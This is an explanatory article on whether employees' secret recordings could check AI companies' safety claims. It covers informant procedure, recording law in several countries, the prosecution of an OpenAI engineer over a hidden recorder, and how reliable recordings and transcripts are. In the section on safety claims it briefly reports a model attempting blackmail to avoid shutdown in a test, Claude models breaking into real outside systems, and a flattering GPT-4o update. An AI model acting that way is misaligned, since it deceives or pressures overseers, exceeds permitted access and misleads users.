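# Secret recording by insiders as a check on AI developers' safety claims

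## How a wired informant works, and what AI developers say about safety

Secret recording by insiders means that someone inside an organisation records conversations without the other speakers' knowledge, so that outsiders can learn what its members say among themselves. American police and federal agents have used it for decades in drug, bribery, price-fixing and organised crime cases. They persuade or pay someone the suspects already trust to carry a recorder into a meeting, and a jury later hears what the suspects said. Some employees have also made secret recordings on their own initiative, hoping to prove to a regulator or a court that their employer was lying.

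Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish a great deal about how carefully they test and guard their systems. Much of it is similarly hard to prove, because it describes decisions that only their own staff witness. An employee who hears something different in a meeting might consider recording it. As of early December 2026, no public record shows an AI employee doing so to test a safety claim. The evidence on how dangerous such recording is, what it proves and what happens to the person afterwards therefore comes from other fields and applies to AI only by analogy.

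### Wires, bugs and the people who use them

A wire is a hidden recorder or transmitter that someone carries into a conversation they take part in. A bug is a hidden device left in place to capture conversations its owner takes no part in, so nobody in the room has agreed to it. Legally, this difference matters more than the device itself. Anyone who confides in a colleague risks having the colleague repeat it, and in *United States v. White* (1971) the Supreme Court let federal agents listen without a warrant through a transmitter that an informant wore.

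Federal policy takes the same approach. Under the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance*, a chapter of the manual for federal prosecutors, agents generally need a court order to plant a bug, and a senior official must approve the application before it reaches a judge. If one participant has agreed to the recording, which the department calls consensual monitoring, agents need no court order. The device may even be installed in a fixed place, as long as the consenting person is present whenever it runs.

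A cooperating insider is a member of an organisation who secretly gathers evidence about it for an outside authority. The handler is the officer who directs the insider and is responsible for the operation. Insiders work under their own names, and their colleagues have no reason to doubt their jobs or histories. An undercover officer is a police employee who arrives under an invented identity and has to build trust from nothing. However, the officer is trained for the work and can return to their own life when the case closes, while the insider has no separate life to return to and the suspects know where they live and work.

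Journalists and activists who record under a false identity answer at most to an editor, and they record in order to publish. In June 2019 Project Veritas, an American activist group known for hidden-camera videos, published footage of Jen Gennai, then head of responsible innovation at Google, talking at a restaurant. Gennai later wrote that the people at the table had claimed to want advice on a mentoring programme. Such recordings capture what an employee will tell a stranger over a meal, which may be very different from what the same employee says in a launch meeting.

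Any of these people can take part in a sting operation, which gives suspects a staged chance to commit or admit wrongdoing while investigators collect evidence. But many insiders who wear a wire record meetings that would have happened anyway.

### A controlled recording, step by step

An agent first recruits an insider. Some insiders face charges and help in exchange for leniency. Others work for money, and the FBI paid its sources an average of $42 million a year between fiscal years 2012 and 2018. A few are employees who reported a concern and agreed to return to work as informants. The agent must justify the choice in an initial suitability report. The Attorney General prescribes the factors for this report, which include the person's motives and reliability and the risk of physical harm to them and their family. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has compared federal agencies'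 policies with these factors.

The rules that bind a handler depend on the agency. The US Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Guidelines Regarding the Use of Confidential Informants* (2002) apply to the Drug Enforcement Administration and the firearms bureau, among others. The FBI has had its own rules since December 2006, the department's *The Attorney General's Guidelines Regarding the Use of FBI Confidential Human Sources*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these introduced a validation process to test whether a source's information is reliable. After two critical reviews by the department's inspector general, the FBI asked for closer oversight in its *Proposed Revisions To The Attorney General Guidelines* (2020), and the Attorney General approved the revisions that December.

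The general guidelines do not always cover an honest employee of a company under investigation. The US Department of Justice says they exclude cooperating defendants and witnesses, as well as "sources of information", people who pass on what they see through routine access at a legitimate business. An agency may choose to apply the guidelines to such people anyway. An employee who hopes for full vetting and written instructions would benefit from asking the handler which category applies to them.

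The handler then needs permission to record. For an ordinary target, and an AI company's executive would normally be one, the US Department of Justice requires two things. A federal prosecutor must advise, orally if need be, that the recording is legal and appropriate, and the head of the agency or a senior delegate must approve it. At the FBI that delegate may be the agent in charge of a field office. Recording a foreign diplomat, or a federal judge under investigation for misconduct, takes written approval from the department in Washington. A request of that kind has to state:

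- why agents want the recording, and which criminal statute is at issue
- whose conversations they expect to capture, and where
- how long they need, up to 90 days at first and 180 in special cases
- what danger the insider faces, if protecting the insider is one of the purposes
- a prosecutor's advice that the plan does not raise the issue of entrapment.

Agencies must keep a record with the same information for routine cases too. Auditors can inspect those files. To check whether agents had followed the rules, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reviewed them in FBI field offices for *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005).

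The department leaves the briefing to each agency's internal procedures, though case law determines much of what a handler has to cover. An insider who talks a reluctant person into a crime gives the defence an entrapment argument. An insider who questions someone already under indictment may make the evidence unusable. In *Massiah v. United States* (1964), the Supreme Court threw out statements that an indicted man had made to a co-defendant whose car carried a government transmitter. Handlers also tell informants that the government will try to protect their identity but cannot guarantee it, and that the FBI, as FAS noted, has no authority to promise that prosecutors will overlook crimes it did not authorise.

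During the meeting, other officers typically listen through a transmitter or wait close by, partly to gather evidence and partly so they can rescue the informant. The US Department of Justice lists informants' safety among its reasons for encouraging the technique. This protection can fail. In 2008, Rachel Hoffman, a 23-year-old informant, died during a drug purchase set up by police in Tallahassee, Florida. Even with officers nearby, the insider works alone in the room. A good recording is often one in which the insider says little, because only the suspects' words will matter later.

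Afterwards the handler recovers the device and notes who spoke, when and where. The original recording goes into an evidence store with a log of everyone who handles it. This log is part of the chain of custody, the documented history of who held the recording from its making to its use, which allows a witness to tell the court that nobody has altered the file. The Internal Revenue Service, whose criminal investigators also record suspects, has its own manual chapter, *Consensual Monitoring* (2024). Instructions to those investigators have required them to preserve each recording whole, including talk unrelated to the case, and to log every contact with the target. They also had to explain why they did not record a contact, which addresses the suspicion that whoever controlled the recorder left out innocent conversations.

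The secrecy ends in court. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires prosecutors to hand over a defendant's own recorded statements on request. *Giglio v. United States* (1972) requires them to disclose promises made to a witness, because a jury may want to give less weight to testimony offered in exchange for a promise. The insider's name usually comes out as well. Under *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the government cannot keep an informant anonymous if the identity would help the defence, which is easy to show when the informant took part in the recorded conversation.

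### The employee who records alone

When an employee records colleagues without an order from a court or agency, this is called self-help evidence gathering, a term that also covers copying documents. It involves only two of the steps above, the meeting and possession of the file.

| Missing step | What the lone employee goes without |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | An outsider's judgement of their motives and of the danger to them |
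| Approval | A prosecutor's advice that the recording is lawful, in a country where some states demand every speaker's consent |
| Briefing | A clear idea of which facts would prove a violation, and a warning against leading questions |
| Live monitoring | Anyone who can hear trouble and step in |
| Recovery and custody | A neutral witness that the file is complete and unaltered |
| Disclosure | A prosecutor with a case in which to use it |

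The gap in approval is probably the most serious for an office worker. The federal exemption that the US Department of Justice cites for its own operations covers a person "acting under color of law", meaning with official authority, so an employee acting alone would need a different one. Live monitoring matters less because an office worker is less likely to face violence than retaliation, which agents nearby could not prevent. Retaliation means harm done to someone for reporting wrongdoing or helping to expose it, such as a bad reference.

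An employee who records alone has the advantage of deciding when to stop and who hears the result, whereas a cooperating insider with charges pending may have little choice about either. But this freedom also weakens the recording as evidence, because listeners have only the employee's word that they selected the recorded material fairly.

### What AI developers say about safety

A safety claim is a developer's public statement about its safety practices, tests or findings. Most appear in four kinds of document or announcement.

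A safety framework sets rules in advance. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, into "High" and "Critical" levels. It commits the company to hold back a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

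Developers publish system cards with individual models to report how they tested them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model had tried to use blackmail to avoid being shut down during a safety test. Fortune (2025) reported that in another test the model had alerted the authorities to "unethical" uses of it. System cards do therefore contain embarrassing results, but the developer still chooses which tests to run and how to describe them.

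In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and reported finding no attempt at concealment.

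AI developers also make public pledges about their conduct that are not specific to one model. Anthropic has said it will not let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop such restrictions, according to the catalogue of insider disclosures kept by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anyone can see whether a card appeared on time, and a researcher can try to make the released model misbehave. But outsiders can't see what the company keeps internal, such as the raw logs of a test, the behaviour of an unreleased model, or the reasons for a decision. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In an account published that May, the company acknowledged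 that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour slightly off before release. OpenAI had released the update anyway because its measurements and trials with users looked good. A recorder would catch that sort of exchange, and the public knows of this one because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Promises about resources are just as hard to verify. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that it had never received close to that amount. No test of a released model could have revealed this. Staffing is also hard to verify. In accounts that AIWI lists, former employees of Elon Musk's company xAI have said that its safety organisation had only two or three people.

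Developers also have reasons, some of them good, to keep such facts to themselves, including trade secrecy and security. In a 2024 open letter, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed to a worse reason, writing that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

### Has anyone in AI done this?

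Insiders at AI companies have disclosed a good deal by other means. Some speak under their own names, while others talk to reporters anonymously. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Elsewhere in the technology industry, the largest revelations have often relied on internal documents. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* traces this pattern through cases such as Frances Haugen's at Meta. None of these people is known to have worn a wire to test an AI developer's safety claim.

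The nearest case is that of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. Prosecutors say he left a recorder in an executive conference room. According to the summary of the allegations in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), he had no authority to enter that room or join its meetings. A later court filing describes dozens of recorded meetings. Their subjects included AI safety, customers and a briefing for a foreign government, according to Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), which relays the New York Times.

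A recording can touch on safety without being an attempt to check a safety claim, and neither the charge against Alfozan nor the motives prosecutors have suggested concern such a claim. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that prosecutors suggested in October that he wanted to improve his business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both. The foreign-government theory has since weakened. When Judge Alex Tse granted bail on 24 November, he said "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and his trial should begin in January, according to *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI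 HQ* (2026) reported that by 3 December prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke the bond.

An employee with better motives than the ones prosecutors allege could still face the same charge, which carries up to five years in prison. In the filing that Al-Monitor quoted, the government argued that whichever motive Alfozan had, "his conduct is criminal".

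## When an employee may legally record a conversation

An employee who records a meeting in the United States has to comply with both federal and state law. Federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, usually requires the other speakers' consent too. A recording can therefore be legal under federal law and a crime under state law. Even if it is legal under both, the employer may be able to fire the person who made it.

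### The federal rule

The main federal rule, in the Wiretap Act of 1968 (18 U.S.C. 2511), makes it a crime to deliberately intercept an oral communication with a device. An oral communication is speech by someone who reasonably expects that nobody is intercepting it. A conversation behind a closed conference room door normally qualifies, but one shouted across a café may not.

Under the act, a person may record a conversation if they are a party to it or if one party has agreed beforehand. This exemption is called one-party consent. It has no further conditions for people acting under colour of law, such as an insider wearing a wire for the FBI. Private individuals lose it if they record "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act" (a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue).

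The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, read this condition narrowly in *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999). A television reporter had taken a job at a telephone psychic company in Los Angeles and secretly filmed her colleagues. They argued that the filming was itself a tort, so her purpose was tortious. The court disagreed because the condition concerns what the person meant to do with the recording afterwards. An employee who tapes an executive to blackmail them loses the exemption, but one who wants to show a regulator that a system card is false probably keeps it. The employer might still argue that disclosing confidential business information was the intended tort.

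That exemption does not cover a bug, even one planted with a good motive, because the act has no general exception for recording in the public interest. In addition to any prosecution, the people recorded can sue, and a court may award $10,000 or more even to someone who lost no money.

### Why police need no warrant for a wire

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. If listening through an informant's microphone counted as a search, police would generally need a warrant. The Supreme Court has considered this question several times since the 1950s and sided with the police.

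In *On Lee v. United States* (1952), an acquaintance of a laundry owner in Hoboken, New Jersey, wore a hidden microphone into the owner's shop. A narcotics agent outside listened as the owner made incriminating remarks about opium. The court found no unlawful search by five votes to four, partly because the owner had let his visitor in and nobody had trespassed. *Lopez v. United States* (1963) concerned a tax agent who recorded a Massachusetts innkeeper offering him a bribe. The agent could have repeated the offer from memory, and the court reasoned that the recorder only made his account more reliable.

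*Katz v. United States* (1967) then put the first of these decisions in doubt. FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth, and the court held that they needed a warrant even though they had not entered the booth. Protection now depended on the speaker's reasonable expectation of privacy, so the absence of a trespass was no longer enough to make listening without a warrant lawful.

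*United States v. White* (1971) resolved the doubt by allowing informants to wear hidden transmitters. Prosecutors could not find the informant who had worn one to talk to a drug suspect, so the agents who had listened in testified instead. Four justices reasoned that a transmitter adds too little to the ordinary risk that a companion will report a conversation. Two more agreed with the result on other grounds. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought people would speak far more guardedly if they suspected that any companion might be transmitting their words. Such caution could do serious harm at an AI developer, where safety work depends on staff voicing half-formed doubts in meetings.

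The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. For an employee acting alone, the limits come from statutes and from the employer's rules.

### California's all-party rule

Section 632 of the California Penal Code makes it a crime to record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone in it. A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably suggest that any party wants to keep it among those present. The section excludes public gatherings and situations where the speakers should expect someone to overhear or record them. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a speaker reasonably expected nobody to be listening in or recording, even if the subject is not secret. A routine staff meeting behind a closed door can therefore be confidential, but a video call that opens with a notice of automatic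 transcription probably is not.

A first offence carries a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment, or both. Anyone recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation, or three times their actual losses if that is more.

The law is less clear for open-plan offices. One of the psychic company's employees also sued over the same hidden camera, and the jury rejected his claim under section 632 because colleagues nearby might have overheard him. But in *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that he could still sue for invasion of privacy, since workers may accept that colleagues will overhear them without accepting that a colleague is secretly filming them.

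Working remotely does not necessarily exempt an employee from the rule either. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's rule to calls that brokerage staff in Georgia, a one-party state, had recorded with clients in California. The rule could also apply to an engineer who joins a San Francisco meeting from Texas and records it.

An exception in section 633 lets listed state and local law enforcement officers, and anyone acting at their direction, including an insider, make recordings that the officers could lawfully make before 1968. Federal agents are not on the list, but federal courts in California generally apply federal law to recordings made for federal cases.

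Section 633.5 lets a participant record without police involvement if they reasonably believe the recording will provide evidence of certain crimes by another person in the conversation. These are:

- extortion, kidnapping and bribery
- felonies involving violence against a person, including human trafficking
- domestic violence
- threatening, obscene or harassing phone calls.

The list does not include fraud or misleading the public about a product's safety. This section would not normally protect an employee who secretly records executives agreeing to hide a test result that shows a danger, however serious.

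### Whether a court may hear an unlawful recording

Section 632 also bars courts and agencies from admitting recordings made in breach of it, except to prove the breach. In *People v. Guzman* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that this bar no longer applies to relevant evidence in criminal cases, because voters had amended the state constitution in 1982 to stop courts excluding such evidence. The case was a prosecution for sexual offences against two children, and the court ruled that the jury could hear a phone call with the defendant's niece that the mother of one child had secretly recorded. Making such a recording is still illegal, so prosecutors could use one against an executive and also charge the employee who made it.

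The ban still applies in civil cases, which include most disputes over dismissal. In *Feldman v. Allstate* (2003), the Ninth Circuit applied it to state-law claims in federal court. A participant can still testify about the conversation from memory, as a California appeals court held in *Frio v. Superior Court* (1988). An employee who records unlawfully may therefore end up giving the same testimony as one who only listened, while also risking prosecution.

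Federal law has its own ban, in 18 U.S.C. 2515, which also covers criminal cases. It keeps unlawfully intercepted speech, and any evidence derived from it, out of courts, agencies and legislative committees. Appeals courts disagree about whether prosecutors may use an illegal recording made without their involvement. The Sixth Circuit allowed this in *United States v. Murdock* (1995), where a wife had taped her husband's calls. The First Circuit had rejected such an exception in *United States v. Vest* (1987).

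A newspaper might be free to publish a secret recording even if its source could go to prison for making it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that a radio host could not be held liable for broadcasting an illegally intercepted phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the interception.

### One meeting in San Francisco, recorded three ways

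Suppose five people at an AI company meet behind a closed door to discuss a system card. An executive tells them to leave out a test in which the model gave useful help with a biological weapon.

| Who records | Federal law | California law | Use in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher in the meeting, acting alone | Legal, unless she has a criminal or tortious purpose | A crime, unless an exception applies | Generally allowed in criminal cases, barred in most civil cases under state law |
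| The same researcher, directed by police | Legal without a warrant | Legal | Generally allowed |
| A colleague who leaves a bug and stays away | A crime | A crime | Barred, with a disputed exception for prosecutors |

Leaving out the test result is not one of the crimes listed in section 633.5, so the researcher who records alone breaks California law. This might change if the executive also talked about bribing a government inspector. If the company fires her and she sues in state court, she can tell the jury what she heard but cannot play the recording. Whistleblower law may protect her in some circumstances, but it does not automatically excuse the offence.

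Police involvement makes a recording legal only if the employee is already acting under an officer's direction when she records. Writing to the FBI that she plans to record does not meet this requirement, and neither does handing over a finished file. The agents would also need a crime to investigate. A misleading system card might be part of a fraud on investors, for example, but a broken promise about testing may not be a crime. If the investigators come from a regulator, she should ask which law lets them direct a recording, because section 633 does not cover every state agency. The side that offers a recording in court must also authenticate it, even if it was made lawfully.

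The colleague's bug is illegal because he was not in the room. If he left it running and attended the next meeting, federal law could treat him as a participant, whose consent is enough, but California would still require everyone's consent.

### The OpenAI recording-device case

Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, is being prosecuted for allegedly planting a recording device at the company. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a security team sweeping an executive conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices found a recorder plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it on or about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's announcement of the arrest.

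The room had no camera at the time. Footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it about half a dozen times that month, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him on 5 October looking behind the television, but the device was no longer there. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 5 October as the day he planted it, which does not fit the dates in the complaint. Prosecutors say he also left a bag in another room, with his wallet, identification and a second recorder inside. On 9 October the FBI arrested him and OpenAI fired him.

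He is charged with one count of intercepting oral communications. The charge carries a prison term and a fine of up to $250,000, and he pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relayed Wall Street Journal reporting.

Besides the device behind the television, the government's evidence includes hundreds of audio files that prosecutors say they found on his personal computer. They say the OpenAI recordings among them come from throughout September (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bugging Case*, 2026, citing CNBC). A recorder installed on 28 September cannot have made the earlier ones. Some of the files had AI-generated transcripts, which prosecutors say he had sorted by date and content. They also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi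 government*, 2026). In October, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

Whether he attended the meetings could be decisive. Prosecutors wrote in a motion quoted by Focal News that he recorded many meetings he "had no authority to, and did not, attend". If he attended others, federal law might allow those recordings under one-party consent, unless he made them for a criminal purpose such as stealing trade secrets. California law would be a separate problem, but the federal charge does not depend on it.

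Most of the argument in court so far has been about whether Alfozan would flee to Saudi Arabia, where he is a citizen. He has lived in the United States since 2011 and became a permanent resident in 2020. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. In May 2026, this person allegedly wrote, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), the Saudi consulate also offered to help pay for his release. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors say that after his arrest, the Saudi government paid for tickets for his wife and infant son, and a Saudi military official rebooked them when that flight fell through.

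On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse found that he was a significant flight risk and ordered him held without bail. Prosecutors warned in a filing for that hearing that their investigation "may result in additional serious charges", Al-Monitor reported.

The defence disputes much of this. Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the October flight was prepaid. He also noted that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under "a general federal recording statute", not with sharing trade secrets (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). Alfozan's later lawyer, David Rizk, said that the military official was a relative of Alfozan's wife by marriage, and that she had left over a visa problem and planned to return. In a motion for release that November, Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted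 finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the recordings include discussions of what may be trade secrets and that the investigation is not finished.

At a hearing on 17 November, Judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027 and said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). A week later, Tse reversed his decision to detain Alfozan and set a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to put up $500,000, and three longstanding friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that he had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He had spent more than six weeks in custody when the bond was set.

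Prosecutors filed their request to revoke his release on 25 November, and KQED reported that a hearing on it was due on 3 December. As of early December 2026, he has not stood trial and is presumed innocent. ABC News noted that the complaint did not explain why he wanted the recordings, and no public source describes them as an attempt to check OpenAI's safety claims.

### Employers' no-recording rules

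An employer may ban recording even where the law allows it. Most American employees work at will, meaning their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid. A company that bans recording can cite the breach as the reason for a dismissal and deny that the employee's safety complaint played any part.

The main federal limit on such bans is the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, set out a general test for workplace rules in *Stericycle* (2023). The board's lawyers must first show that a rule could reasonably discourage employees from using their rights. The board judges this from the perspective of a worker who depends on the job and is considering using those rights. The employer can then defend the rule by proving that it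 serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule would not protect.

A total ban on recording is hard to defend under this test. In *Whole Foods Market* (2015), the board applied an earlier test, also relatively favourable to employees, and struck down a grocery chain's ban on recording without a manager's permission. It reasoned that employees might need recordings to document things like unsafe equipment. But in *Boeing* (2017), the board upheld restrictions on cameras at an aircraft manufacturer that did classified work. An AI developer would probably make a similar security argument, which would be strongest for meetings about unreleased models or model weights.

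The board replaced the earlier test with *Boeing* and later replaced *Boeing* with *Stericycle*, each time after a new president's appointees had changed its majority. Republican appointees regained control around the start of 2026, so an employee should check that *Stericycle* is still in force before relying on it.

The National Labor Relations Act may not do much to protect employees who record evidence about safety claims. It does not cover managers or supervisors, who attend many of the meetings where companies decide on releases. It also protects action over working conditions, and a misleading public statement about a model is not clearly a working condition. Two engineers who record a manager threatening staff for raising safety concerns would have a better case than one engineer who records a discussion of test results. Breaking California's consent law could weaken either case.

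### The United Kingdom and Germany

In the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, a participant who secretly records a meeting for their own use does not normally commit a crime. But data protection and confidentiality law may limit what they do with the recording, and their employer may treat secret recording as misconduct.

The leading employment case is *Phoenix House v Stockman* (2019). Tatiana Stockman, who worked in finance at a charity, secretly recorded a meeting with its human resources department. After she won a claim for unfair dismissal, the charity argued that she should receive no compensation because it would have fired her for the recording if it had known about it. The tribunal found that she had not been trying to trap anyone and reduced part of her award by 10% because of the recording. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld that decision.

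The appeal judges said that secret recording is usually misconduct, except in pressing circumstances, but does not always justify dismissal. They distinguished an employee who sets out to entrap a manager from one who is confused or vulnerable and wants an accurate record. It also matters whether the employee lied or broke a clear rule, and whether the conversation was about their own employment or highly confidential business. This last factor would count against a researcher who recorded a meeting about an unreleased model, even if they had a good reason for recording it.

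British tribunals often admit secret recordings if they are relevant, but have distinguished between discussions the employee attended and those held without the employee. In *Amwell View School v Dogherty* (2006), a school employee had recorded her disciplinary hearings and the panel's private discussions after she left the room. The Employment Appeal Tribunal admitted the recordings of the hearings but excluded those of the private discussions.

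Germany is much stricter. Section 201 of its Criminal Code makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without authorisation, even for a participant in the conversation, with a penalty of up to three years in prison or a fine. The section has an exception for making private speech public to protect overriding public interests, but this covers disclosure and gives employees no general right to record. When deciding whether to admit a secret recording, German courts weigh the speaker's rights against the need for evidence, and merely wanting proof is usually not enough. The Federal Labour Court held in 2012 that secretly recording a meeting with a manager can in principle justify dismissal without notice.

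## What a recording can prove about a safety claim

A recording is very good evidence of what people said, but weaker evidence that what they said was true. An AI executive who says on tape that the team never ran a promised test may be telling the truth, but may also be joking, mistaken or talking about a different model. Courts have dealt with similar doubts in criminal cases for decades, and linguists have measured some of the mistakes listeners make.

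### What a recording adds to a witness

In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, described their conversations to a Senate committee in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. It turned out that Nixon had been taping them. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with transcripts of the tapes. Dean was right that Nixon knew about the Watergate cover-up, but hardly anything in his account of one important meeting matched what the two men had said.

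An employee who describes a release meeting from memory might correctly remember that the leadership knew about a bad test result, but she could easily be wrong about who mentioned it or which model it concerned. The company's lawyers would use those errors to attack everything else she said. A recording preserves the exact words, along with the tone, pauses and any laughter. It also makes the case less dependent on her honesty, which matters if the company has fired her and describes her as bitter.

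Recordings are especially useful for showing what someone knew. Proving that a company's statement was fraudulent generally requires showing that it was false and that the speaker knew this or was reckless about it. People tend to be more careful about admitting such things in writing than in conversation. Investigators used an employee's tapes from the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia to examine what managers knew when they reported on the plant's backup generators.

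### How a recording gets into court

The side that offers a recording must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. The standard in US federal courts is low. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is genuine (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). A person who took part in the conversation can usually meet this standard by testifying that the recording is accurate, and someone who knows the speakers' voices can identify them. A recording from a bug is harder to authenticate because the bug's owner was not in the room and cannot say what happened there.

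Courts have also used longer checklists. In *United States v. McKeever* (1958), a federal judge in New York asked for proof that the device worked, that the operator could use it and that nobody had altered the recording. The judge also asked how the recording had been kept, who was speaking and whether they had spoken voluntarily. Most courts now treat this list as guidance. A gap in the chain of custody will not normally keep a recording out, but the other side can use it to argue that the jury should not trust the recording.

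The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. Rule 801(d)(2) makes an exception for an opponent's own statements. In a lawsuit against a company, this covers what its employees said about matters within their jobs while they worked there. If the head of testing says of a safety test, "we never ran it", a court can treat the remark as evidence against the company that the test did not happen. The same remark from a recruiter who heard it secondhand would probably not qualify. In a prosecution of one executive, prosecutors would need another rule to admit a colleague's remark, such as the one for statements by co-conspirators.

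Courts normally admit the recording employee's own words on the tape only as context for the answers. If she plays a short clip, the company can use Rule 106 to require her to play any other part that the jury should in fairness hear at the same time. This helps the company only if she has kept the rest of the recording.

Judges often let jurors read a transcript while they listen to a recording. In *United States v. McMillan* (1974), a federal appeals court said that the two sides should preferably agree on a transcript, and that the jury could otherwise receive each side's version. The recording remains the evidence, and the transcript is only an aid. Experiments suggest that jurors often can't hear where a transcript is wrong, though this approach assumes they can.

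### Transcripts that change what people hear

Hidden recorders often produce poor audio. The device may be in a bag or under clothing, far from the key speaker, in a room where several people are talking. Listeners then rely heavily on what they expect to hear, and reading a transcript shapes those expectations, an effect psychologists call priming.

*‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there* (Fraser, 2018) tested priming with a minute of very indistinct audio from an Australian murder trial. The police transcript included the words "at the start we made a pact", which had helped to convict the defendant. Earlier research had shown that the transcript was wrong. Fraser asked 76 native English speakers with good hearing to write down what they heard, without any help. None wrote anything like the police phrase.

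She then asked 39 of them to look for the police phrase and the other 37 to look for "Adelaide bank account", a phrase she had made up to roughly fit the sounds. All 37 said they heard the made-up phrase, and 25 of them were definite. Only one of the 76 had written the made-up phrase in full on first listening, although 19 had written "bank account". The police phrase fitted the sounds badly, but 11 of the 39 still said they heard it in the expected place.

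The suggestion also changed what people heard elsewhere in the recording. Few people heard "bank" in the opening seconds at first, but more than a third of those who transcribed the audio again after listening for "Adelaide bank account" wrote it there. They seem to have decided that the conversation was about banking and interpreted other sounds to fit. Jurors know far more than this about a case before they hear a recording, so they may be even more suggestible.

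Judges and lawyers are supposed to catch bad transcripts before a jury sees them. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, argue that this check fails because it relies on judges' and lawyers' confidence in what they hear. Their experiment used the emergency call in which David Bain, in New Zealand, reported finding his family dead. A court convicted him of the murders in 1995. Before his retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that he was wrong, so the court had those seconds removed, and the jury acquitted Bain.

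Fraser and Kinoshita played part of the call to 50 students. On first listening, nobody heard the officer's phrase, 19 heard no words, and about a third heard "I can't breathe". The researchers then told the students that some people heard one of the two phrases, and later that some people heard the other. About half the students accepted the officer's phrase when it was suggested, and most of them were confident. Among those who accepted it as the first suggestion, all but one changed their minds when the other phrase was suggested.

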